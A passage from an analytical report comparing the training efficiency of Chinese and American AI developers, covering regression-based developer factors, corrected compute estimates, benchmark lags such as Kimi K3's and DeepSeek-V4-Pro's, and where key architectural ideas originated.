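| Qwen | 0.667 (0.198) | 7× | 2× to 22× |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6× | 2× to 19× |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 5× | 1× to 23× |
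| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3× | 0.6× to 8× |

The coefficients for Nvidia, Microsoft, 01-AI, Qwen and Google are clearly different from zero, and Meta's is borderline. The coefficients for DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI aren't clearly different from zero, so these data can't show that any of those four is more efficient than a small developer.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the slope as exact. With the same coefficient, Microsoft's factor would be 27× if the slope were one standard error higher and 230× if it were one standard error lower. The standard errors also can't reflect how much a developer's own models vary, because the regression makes the errors within each developer cancel out.

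Models' efficiency varies widely even after accounting for developer and release period. A model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, while Qwen's efficiency factor is only three times DeepSeek's. Some of this variation reflects specialization, since a model built for programming will do worse on a test of general knowledge. Tuning to a benchmark can also distort individual results. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a version of Meta's smallest Llama 3.2 model that scored 83% on the reasoning test BBH. The next-best version scored 36%.

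The group of small developers is also an odd baseline. The researchers found token counts for 211 base models, on which 770 leaderboard models depend. Many small developers had therefore only fine-tuned another company's model, so their results already include that company's methods.

### The error in DeepSeek's compute

An appendix to the study gives DeepSeek-V3's training compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, or about 6 × 10²⁵, which comes from multiplying all 671 billion parameters by 14.8 trillion tokens and by six. But V3 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so the correct figure is 3.3 × 10²⁴, 18 times lower.

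If the researchers had overcounted every DeepSeek model by as much, the company's true factor would be about 41×, close to Microsoft's and Nvidia's, rather than 2.3×. The true factor is probably between the two, because DeepSeek has also released dense models, for which the formula is right. The same mistake may affect other developers' mixtures of experts, and correcting it would also change the slope, so getting a reliable number would require running the regression again.

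### Large models only

The researchers repeated the regression on the 61 models from major developers that used the most compute. The published coefficients for this group are relative to Nvidia, but it is easier to compare the developers with DeepSeek:

| Developer | Efficiency relative to DeepSeek, all models | Efficiency relative to DeepSeek, large models |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 5.9× | 7.0× |
| OpenAI | 4.6× | 4.2× |
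| Anthropic | 3.8× | 2.4× |
| Microsoft | 27× | 1.3× |
| Google | 2.7× | 1.1× |
| 01-AI | 10× | 0.6× |
| Qwen | 3.1× | 0.17× |
| Meta | 2.1× | 0.14× |
| Nvidia | 27× | 0.000006× |

Among large models, DeepSeek rises from last place to sixth. It is almost six times as efficient as Qwen in this group, even with its compute overcounted, whereas Qwen is three times as efficient as DeepSeek in the full sample. Nvidia falls from first place to last, with DeepSeek estimated to be 160,000 times as efficient. No real difference in methods could explain a gap that large. The likely cause is that the sample includes very few large Nvidia models.

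The three leaders among large models are all American companies that don't publish their training compute, so the researchers used estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, an independent website. An error in an estimate throws off the company's efficiency by the same factor. For instance, if OpenAI used a tenth of the assumed compute, it is ten times as efficient as the table shows. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its size, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's first place.

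### Teacher models and synthetic data

The developer factors include everything that raises a score without adding to the counted compute. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this, listing high-quality datasets and teacher models among the possible sources of a developer's advantage. Microsoft, for example, trained its Phi models on a lot of text generated by OpenAI's models, which makes Microsoft look more efficient.

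Nvidia's Minitron 4B is an even clearer case. It is the smallest model from a major developer to reach a corrected score of 15% on MMLU-Pro. According to the study, it took 10^21.4 FLOP, 50 times less than Google's Flan-UL2, which had reached that score by January 2023. That much compute can train a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens. This was enough because Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and then distilling the larger model into it, and the 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the distillation.

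The study attributes about half of this 50-fold reduction to developers' own techniques and half to shared progress. Counting the compute used to train the larger model would eliminate much of the reduction. The regression can't separate Chinese developers' borrowed gains from their original ones either.

### How much of frontier performance compute explains

The study's most prominent result is that compute explains 80% to 90% of frontier performance. That percentage is a share of the best model's total log-odds score, so it depends on how much compute one treats as zero. The change in score from one leading model to another is easier to interpret.

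Llama 2 70B was the best model in the first period, with a corrected score of 30.2%, and GPT-4.5 was the best in the last, with 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. In the regression, extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between OpenAI and Meta 0.3. GPT-4.5's own term subtracted 1.3, which means the model did worse than expected from its compute.

One reason may be that the study overestimates GPT-4.5's compute. It uses about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 5,000 times as much as for Llama 2. At the speed and price DeepSeek gives for V3, about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU hour and $2 an hour, that would cost $6.6 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs for 2024, including GPT-4.5's, cost about $500 million in total. At the same rates, that would buy around 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a tenth of the study's figure.

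With 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the same slope, extra compute would account for 2.0 of the 2.5, or about 80%. But the regression on large models gives a slope of only 0.467, which would reduce compute's share to 1.2, or about half. A shallow slope has some theoretical support. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calculates from a standard scaling law that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Near the top of the scale, a slope of 0.789 implies only 7.5 times as much, and a slope of 0.467 implies 30 times.

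The researchers also reran their analysis without the 16 models whose compute they had taken from LifeArchitect.ai, and concluded that compute still dominated. Without those models, DeepSeek-V3 is the best late model, scoring 73.2%, and its log-odds are 1.8 higher than Llama 2's. (The published table gives 2.5, which doesn't match the two models' scores.) They attribute 1.5 to extra compute, but they used the inflated figure for V3's compute. The correct figure is only about four times Llama 2's, which accounts for 0.5. So among models with published compute, better methods and data explain most of the improvement in the best score.

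The regression may also attribute some algorithmic progress to compute, because it assumes that an efficiency gain is equally large at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this assumption misspecified, since many past gains grew with training compute. Such gains would make the slope steeper over time, and the regression would count them as an effect of compute. Mertens and colleagues tested for this and found that the slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last. The rise was not statistically significant, but the standard errors are too large to rule out an important change.

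Compute is still the largest measured factor across all 809 models, explaining 32% of the variation in their scores. Among major developers' models, it explains 45%. Developer effects explain 14% to 34%, depending on the sample. Nearly half of the variation in the full sample remains unexplained.

### The shared gain of 7.5×

By the study's estimate, shared progress cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5× a year, close to the historical rate of 3×.

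This agreement is less impressive than it looks. The coefficient for the middle period is slightly higher than the one for the last, so the regression shows no shared progress after mid-2024. The gain also depends heavily on the sample. Among major developers' models, it is 2.2× and not statistically significant. It is 1.7× among the smaller half of those models and 51× among the larger half. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gain is 11× for the full sample.

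### What this implies for Chinese developers

The study gives no good reason to think that Chinese developers as a group are either more or less efficient than American ones. The geometric mean is 7× for the three Chinese factors and 14× for the seven American ones. Without Microsoft and Nvidia, whose factors depend heavily on teacher models, the American mean is 8×. Correcting the figure for DeepSeek's compute would raise the Chinese mean, possibly to about 19×.

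The data also end before most of the releases that made Chinese developers prominent. DeepSeek-V3 is in the sample, but Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 came later. The researchers excluded ten reasoning models because they couldn't measure the compute those models use when answering. When the researchers included these models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier.

MMLU-Pro is a poor test of the reinforcement learning methods that several Chinese developers have published. Zhang and colleagues found that base models score almost as well on it as the best post-trained models, while post-training improves mathematics scores much more. A developer with unusually good post-training would therefore gain little from it in the main regression.

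There is stronger evidence that efficiency varies widely, both between developers and among one developer's models. This finding doesn't depend on the exact ranking, and the developer factors are similar whether time is measured by quarter or with a smooth trend. A single efficient model, Chinese or American, is therefore weak evidence that its developer has better methods overall.

### Evidence from newer models

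Nobody seems to have re-estimated the developer factors with models from later in 2025 and 2026. In the closest later work, Zhang and colleagues tested about 2,400 more open-weight models released between April 2024 and March 2026, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They estimated the score that 98% of models stay below at each amount of pre-training compute, but did not compare developers. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score is 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5.

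On MMLU-Pro and three other tests, the estimated ceiling on scores at a given amount of compute barely moved from one period to the next, and newer models mostly stayed below it. In mathematics the ceiling kept rising, mainly for models trained with a lot of compute. The flat ceilings on the other four tests suggest that the best open developers, including Chinese ones, did little to reduce the compute needed for broad knowledge, though a ceiling that ignores the top 2% could miss one exceptional developer. Small models improved greatly on MMLU-Pro, where the estimated ceiling for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 15% to 52% over the period the dataset covers. But that comparison holds the number of parameters fixed rather than the compute, so some of the improvement probably came from training on more text.

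## How far Chinese models lag and what the lag implies

How long Chinese models take to match American ones is another, rougher measure of efficiency. A developer with a tenth of the compute should fall well behind, so if it stays close, better methods or borrowed capability must be making up part of the difference. But estimates of the lag vary widely. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, they ranged from a few weeks to about eight months.

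### How to compute a lag

A model's lag is the time between the frontier first reaching its measured capability and the model's own release. New models come out weeks or months apart and almost never have the same score, so the lag depends on which frontier model one counts from. K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and scores 157.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February, scores 156.2, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March, scores 158.6. K3's lag is therefore 5.3 months if one counts from GPT-5.3 Codex, the last frontier model it outscored, or 4.4 months from GPT-5.4 Pro, the first with a higher score.

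The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to estimate the lag from trend lines through the scores. Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier reaches K3's score at about 10 February, which gives a lag of 5.1 months. A trend line depends less on the dates of individual releases, but it hides sudden changes of pace.

Errors in the scores affect the estimated lag more than the choice of method does. The 90% confidence interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Even if the American scores were exact, that range means K3's lag, counted from the first frontier model that beat it, could be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.1 months.

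### The Epoch Capabilities Index

ECI uses a statistical model much like the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

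Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The table applies both ways of counting to data from September 2026.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Months since the first frontier model that beat it | Months since the last frontier model it beat |
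|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 156.4 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, updated | August 2026 | 155.2 | 6.2 | 8.0 |

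Six models set a new Chinese record between January and August 2026. Their average lag was 5.4 months by the first method and 6.8 by the second. Epoch AI seems to have used something like the second method, because its minimum lag was four months and R1's lag is only about one month by the first. If so, the average has barely changed from Epoch AI's seven months, although K3's lag was shorter than most.

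A lag in months also doesn't account for how fast the frontier is moving. Chinese models are fewer months behind than in 2024, but they are no closer in capability because the frontier is moving faster. It has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 before. In May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 scored slightly below the original GPT-4, then 14 months old, but it was only 3 points behind the best American model. K3's lag is a third as long, but it came out 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.

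Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison because most of the best open models are Chinese. An early version found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months, or 8 points. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, though, 8 points is seven months of progress. The two figures probably differ because scores jump between releases. For example, Kimi K2.6 was 7.6 points below the frontier, or six and a half months at the usual pace, but the frontier had jumped past its score only five months earlier.

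### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek-V4

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, estimated that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, based on nine benchmarks in five fields. It found the model's performance similar to GPT-5's (CAISI, 2026).

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
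| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 96 | 94 | 99 |

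CAISI used a simpler statistical model than Epoch AI's to combine the results. In CAISI's version, the chance that AI model i solves task j is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θ is the AI model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then converted θ to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4-Pro's.

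V4-Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6, which was less than three months old, on all five science and mathematics tests. The eight-month lag comes mostly from CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. These three tests made up about half of V4-Pro's result because CAISI weighted each field equally, and CTF-Archive was the only hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 the only abstract reasoning test.

That makes the choice of tests important, and outsiders can't check all of them. PortBench is CAISI's own test, and its tasks are secret, as are those in the ARC-AGI-2 set. CAISI also estimated V4-Pro's hacking score from only part of the test. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to look good. The commerce secretary announced that "American AI dominates" when CAISI published its first tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025.

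Most of these objections have good answers. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model correctly. Keeping tests secret also prevents developers from training on them. V4-Pro's lag on ECI, which doesn't use PortBench, is 8.5 months by the shorter way of counting. The eight-month estimate therefore looks about right for this model, but not for China as a whole, because Kimi K2.6 had come out four days earlier with a higher ECI score.

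DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro lagged by three to six months, a longer lag than its published scores imply. CAISI calculates that those scores would put V4-Pro level with American models about two months old.

### Cyber ability

Chinese models have usually lagged further in hacking, the ability governments watch most closely, than in other areas. In May 2026, Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

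In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a somewhat shorter lag. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In UK AISI's 2025 tests, open models had been six to ten months behind.

The institute also tests models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it came out. This evidence is weaker because it covers few networks, and it is unclear whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going.

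K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the best American models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The assessment does not convert these results into a lag in months.

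### Whether K3 closed the gap

Soon after K3's release, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes his view that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag. According to Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, the new estimate was "a matter of weeks". Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) claimed that the US no longer had a lead, relying mainly on user votes in Arena's rankings.

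Some tests support a gap of weeks. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 calculates that K3 lags by 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 months using trend lines. But agent tasks and short programming tasks make up 58% of that index. The gap is large on harder mathematics. The Decoder reports that K3 solved about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%.

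Most people who looked at a wider range of tests estimated a lag of several months. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thought K3 had cut the lag from 6–9 months to 3–5. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated four months or more, with six as his best guess. He also cited the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's pre-training was about eight months behind. If that is right, K3's post-training must lag less than its pre-training, which fits Mowshowitz's suspicion that distillation helped.

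Estimates from autumn 2026 are similar:

- The nonprofit Mozilla calculated 4.4 months for open models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It used data from the evaluator METR on how long a task AI agents can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models.
- In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open model on a cyber version of ECI, is six to seven months behind. Open models are about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.
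- In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and measures against distillation.

Some news reports give the gap as a percentage difference in test scores, but these percentages reveal little about how many months behind Chinese models are. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%. K3's ECI score is also 3% below Claude Fable 5's, but the frontier takes more than four months to advance by that much.

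### What distorts the estimates

GLM-5.2 shows how much depends on the test:

| Measurement of GLM-5.2 | Comparable American model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| UK AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 |
| ECI | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 |

The first figure comes from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and the third from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

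Tuning to public benchmarks probably explains part of the spread. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 75% and GPT-5.5 at 81% on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but at 42% and 78% on PortBench, which is secret. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench it was clearly below the older Opus 4.6. PortBench is also harder than SWE-bench Verified, which could also explain the wider gap, because harder tests separate strong models better. In mathematics, GLM-5.2 and the four models CAISI compared it with all scored 95% or more, so even a large difference in ability would hardly show.

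Developers' own results have further problems. Moonshot ran all of K3's tests at maximum reasoning effort, a setting at which K3 uses more tokens than its rivals typically do. The 35 benchmarks included 12 for vision and 12 for agents, but none for hacking or very long texts.

The lag varies by skill, and the pattern has held for more than a year, so the differences are not just noise. In late 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1 to 91.8, but solved only 40.0% of the hacking tasks in Cybench, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%. Chinese models do best where answers are short and easy to check. An average over many skills therefore understates their ability in mathematics competitions and overstates it on long, unfamiliar tasks.

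Release dates are another source of error, since companies have their models before the public does. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese developers also hold models back, but scaling01 thinks American companies test theirs for safety much more thoroughly, which could add about a month to the real lag.

The strongest unreleased models affect how long Chinese developers will need to catch up with the best existing model, but not K3's backward-looking lag, because K3 hadn't reached their level. scaling01 estimated an ECI score of 161 for Mythos Preview and projected that Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced. This forward-looking lag is about twice the backward-looking one, but much less certain.

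### From months to efficiency

To turn a lag into an efficiency gain, suppose the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor g each year. A Chinese developer trains with R times less compute than the leader, and its methods are M times as efficient as the leader's on the same date. Its effective compute is then M/R of the leader's. If the lag is L years, that is the level the leader had reached L years earlier, so

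M/R = 1/g^L

and therefore

L = ln(R/M) / ln g, M = R/g^L

With training compute growing 4× a year and algorithms improving 3× a year, g is 12. A developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods would lag by ln 10 / ln 12 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. If it lags by only seven months, M is 10/12^(7/12), or 2.3. This 2.3× includes any gain from distillation, which could account for all of it.

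The result changes a lot with the assumptions. The 3× rate covers only pre-training, but the lags come from tests of finished models, so a rate that includes post-training fits better. The table therefore also uses Anson Ho's guess of 10× a year for all of training and the fivefold growth in compute from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Leader's compute advantage | Lag with equal methods | M for a 7-month lag | M for a 5-month lag |
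|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12× (4 × 3) | 5× | 7.8 months | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 12× | 10× | 11.1 months | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 12× | 16× | 13.4 months | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| 50× (5 × 10) | 5× | 4.9 months | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 50× | 10× | 7.1 months | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 50× | 16× | 8.5 months | 1.6 | 3.1 |

At the faster growth rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute and no advantage in methods would lag by seven months, which is the average lag Epoch AI observed. So the average lag alone doesn't show that Chinese methods are better.

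The compute ratio is just as hard to estimate. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking, a ratio of 16, but it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶, about 120 times K2 Thinking's, although Grok 4's ECI score is less than a point higher. Moonshot would look nearly eight times more efficient if Grok 4 were used as the leader instead of GPT-5. GPT-5 is the better choice because, unlike Grok 4, it was at the frontier. The ratio should also compare training runs, not companies' total chips. Lambert points out that Chinese laboratories have had fewer users to serve, so they could spend more of their compute on training.

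Both K3's training compute and the leader's are guesses. If the leader's has grown fourfold a year since GPT-5, it was about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2026, which is 12 times K3's if Moonshot used 33 trillion tokens. A five-month lag then implies that K3's methods, including anything borrowed, were about 4× as efficient as the leader's. With the faster growth rates, which also raise the leader's assumed compute, they were about 3× as efficient. K3's compute could be half or one and a half times the figure used here, and M would change in inverse proportion.

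The formula also assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that the frontier grew steadily during the lag, and that a method is equally valuable at every scale. If some gains grow with training compute, the leader gets more out of the same methods, and M understates how good the follower's methods are. Each extra month of lag lowers M by about 19% if g is 12 and by 28% if g is 50, so the month that safety testing may hide is a significant correction.

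Comparing DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-5 gives an estimate that doesn't depend on g. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out 8.5 months after GPT-5, used 6.8 times less training compute, and scored slightly lower. This implies that the compute needed for this level of capability fell by about 15× a year, close to MIRI's median catch-up rate of 16×. The calculation depends on the speculative figure for GPT-5's training compute, but it suggests that DeepSeek caught up at about the normal speed for a follower.

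## How the gains compare with Western work

The efficiency gains in the five Chinese releases vary in size, in what they save and in how well outsiders have tested them.

| Model | Main new element | Gain according to the developer | Outside evidence | What it saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Many small experts | 2.5× over a dense model | About 2× for mixtures of experts in general | Training compute |
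| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent attention | KV cache 4.7 to 7.3 times smaller than rivals' | Follows from the published design | Running cost |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning with GRPO | None given | About 10× for reasoning training in general | Training compute, but answers cost more |
| Kimi K2 | Muon in a trillion-parameter model | 1.9× | 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters, slightly more with later changes | Training compute |
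| DeepSeek-V4 | Compressed attention | 3.7 times less computation per token at a million tokens | A rough count of operations agrees | Running cost |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Constrained hyper-connections | Lower error, no overall figure | A little under 1.2× | Training compute |
| Kimi K3 | Delta attention, Attention Residuals, latent experts, new training recipe | 2.5× over K2 | Some parts confirmed in smaller models | Training compute, and running cost on long texts |

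Apart from reasoning training, which OpenAI demonstrated first, no single component has cut training compute by more than about 2× in outside tests. The bigger savings are in running models on long texts.

### Who published the ideas first

The main components of the Chinese models only partly support the common claim that American laboratories come up with new ideas and Chinese laboratories refine them.

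| Component | First published by | First used in a very large model by |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, in its modern form | Google, 2017 | Google |
| Small experts combined with shared ones | DeepSeek, January 2024 | DeepSeek |
| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | DeepSeek |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | DeepSeek |
| Multi-token prediction | Meta, April 2024 | DeepSeek |
| Muon | American researchers, 2024 | Moonshot |
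| Hyper-connections | ByteDance, 2024 | DeepSeek |
| Delta-rule attention | Swiss researchers, 2021 | Alibaba and Moonshot |
| Latent experts | Nvidia, January 2026 | Nvidia |

Multi-token prediction, Muon and delta-rule attention fit the claim, since Western researchers published them and Chinese companies scaled them up. Four other components are Chinese in origin. American companies both published and scaled up the remaining two.

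Ideas about mixtures of experts have moved in both directions between Chinese and Western developers. Google's 2017 design used fairly large experts, and DeepSeek split them into smaller ones and added shared experts. Nvidia's *LatentMoE* (2026) then proposed improving on DeepSeek's design by compressing each token's representation before sending it to the experts. Nvidia first scaled this up in a 120-billion-parameter model, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Three months later, Moonshot released K3 with what it calls "Stable LatentMoE", a name that suggests it took the idea from Nvidia.

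The table makes Chinese companies look more dominant at scaling up than they probably are. It starts from components of Chinese models, so it leaves out American ideas that Chinese developers never adopted, as well as everything that closed laboratories keep secret.

A broader count gives Chinese developers a smaller share of the ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 listed for V3. Barnett warns that even this share probably overstates the Chinese contribution, because developers tend to cite their own work. But the count covers only pre-training, so it leaves out GRPO, and it gives minor and major changes equal weight.

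Refining an idea can also be hard. Muon's advantage shrank in larger models until Moonshot added weight decay, and DeepSeek had to develop its own method for training reasoning models because OpenAI had kept its method secret. In both cases the Chinese company did much of the work that made the idea useful to others.

### Western use of Chinese methods

A developer that uses a method in its own expensive training run risks money on the method working. Several developers outside China have done this with DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design. Nvidia credits DeepSeek for the small and shared experts in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). A university team in Abu Dhabi uses the same design in the two mixture-of-experts models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026, unrelated to Kimi K2). For three of its dense models, the team copied the depth, width and attention layout of Alibaba's Qwen3.

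In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* reports that Inkling's experts follow DeepSeek-V3's design. Raschka adds that Thinking Machines trained most of the model with Muon. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), Inkling also has extra layers that draft several tokens ahead to speed up generation, as V3 does.

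None of the three developers adopted latent attention in these models. They all use grouped-query attention, the method DeepSeek had replaced. Inkling and Nvidia's models save memory by using full attention in only some of their layers, 11 of 66 in Inkling's case. If Inkling's keys and values have 128 numbers each, as V3's do, these layers store 11 × 2 × 8 × 128 = 22,528 numbers per token, compared with 61 × 576 = 35,136 for V3. Inkling's other layers store only the latest 512 tokens. Latent attention works well, but it is not the only way to get a small cache, and it has had less influence outside China than DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design.

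Western developers also train their models on the output of Chinese ones. To post-train its largest model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia had DeepSeek-V3.2 work through command-line tasks and collected about 370,000 conversations. Models from MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba, along with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, supplied examples of web search and software repair. Alibaba's models also wrote some of the pre-training text. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 and other open models to start Inkling's post-training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Most of the post-training compute went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

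Some American companies build directly on Chinese weights. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, built its Composer 2 and 2.5 models on Kimi K2.5, and said in its launch post that both started from "the same open-source checkpoint" (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026). DoorDash's technology chief says the company gives its lower-level work to Kimi K2.6 (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Airbnb's chief executive has said that its customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026).

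These companies clearly find the models good for the price. But their choices are weak evidence about training efficiency, because a company that downloads free weights has no reason to care how much compute was used to train them. The companies may also have chosen these models for lack of alternatives. Cursor released both Composer models before Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling came out, and the best American models were closed.

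### Chinese use of Western and Chinese methods

Chinese developers borrow at least as much from the West. Besides the components in the table, they rely on the transformer, the AdamW optimizer and OpenAI's demonstration that reasoning training works. Chinese companies also borrow from each other unusually quickly. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) notes that K2's architecture is similar to V3's. Zhipu has adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, and Moonshot used it in K3.1 Pro. According to Raschka, Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's delta attention with DeepSeek's latent attention, sparse attention and constrained hyper-connections.

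Much of the efficiency that seems to be one company's therefore comes from methods published by a group of developers. A Chinese company can be at the frontier of efficiency even if most of its methods come from other companies. Publication also makes it hard for a company to keep the gains to itself. The Abu Dhabi team trained its largest model on about 17 trillion tokens with 23.6 billion active parameters, which takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the compute used for Inkling. In the team's own tests, the model still ranked first or second among five open models on most agent and programming tasks, though it was behind on expert-level science.

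### Comparison with American open-weight models

Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling allow a more direct comparison, because their developers have published enough to calculate training compute. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 55 billion active parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. Thinking Machines trained Inkling, with 41 billion, on 45 trillion. The usual formula gives

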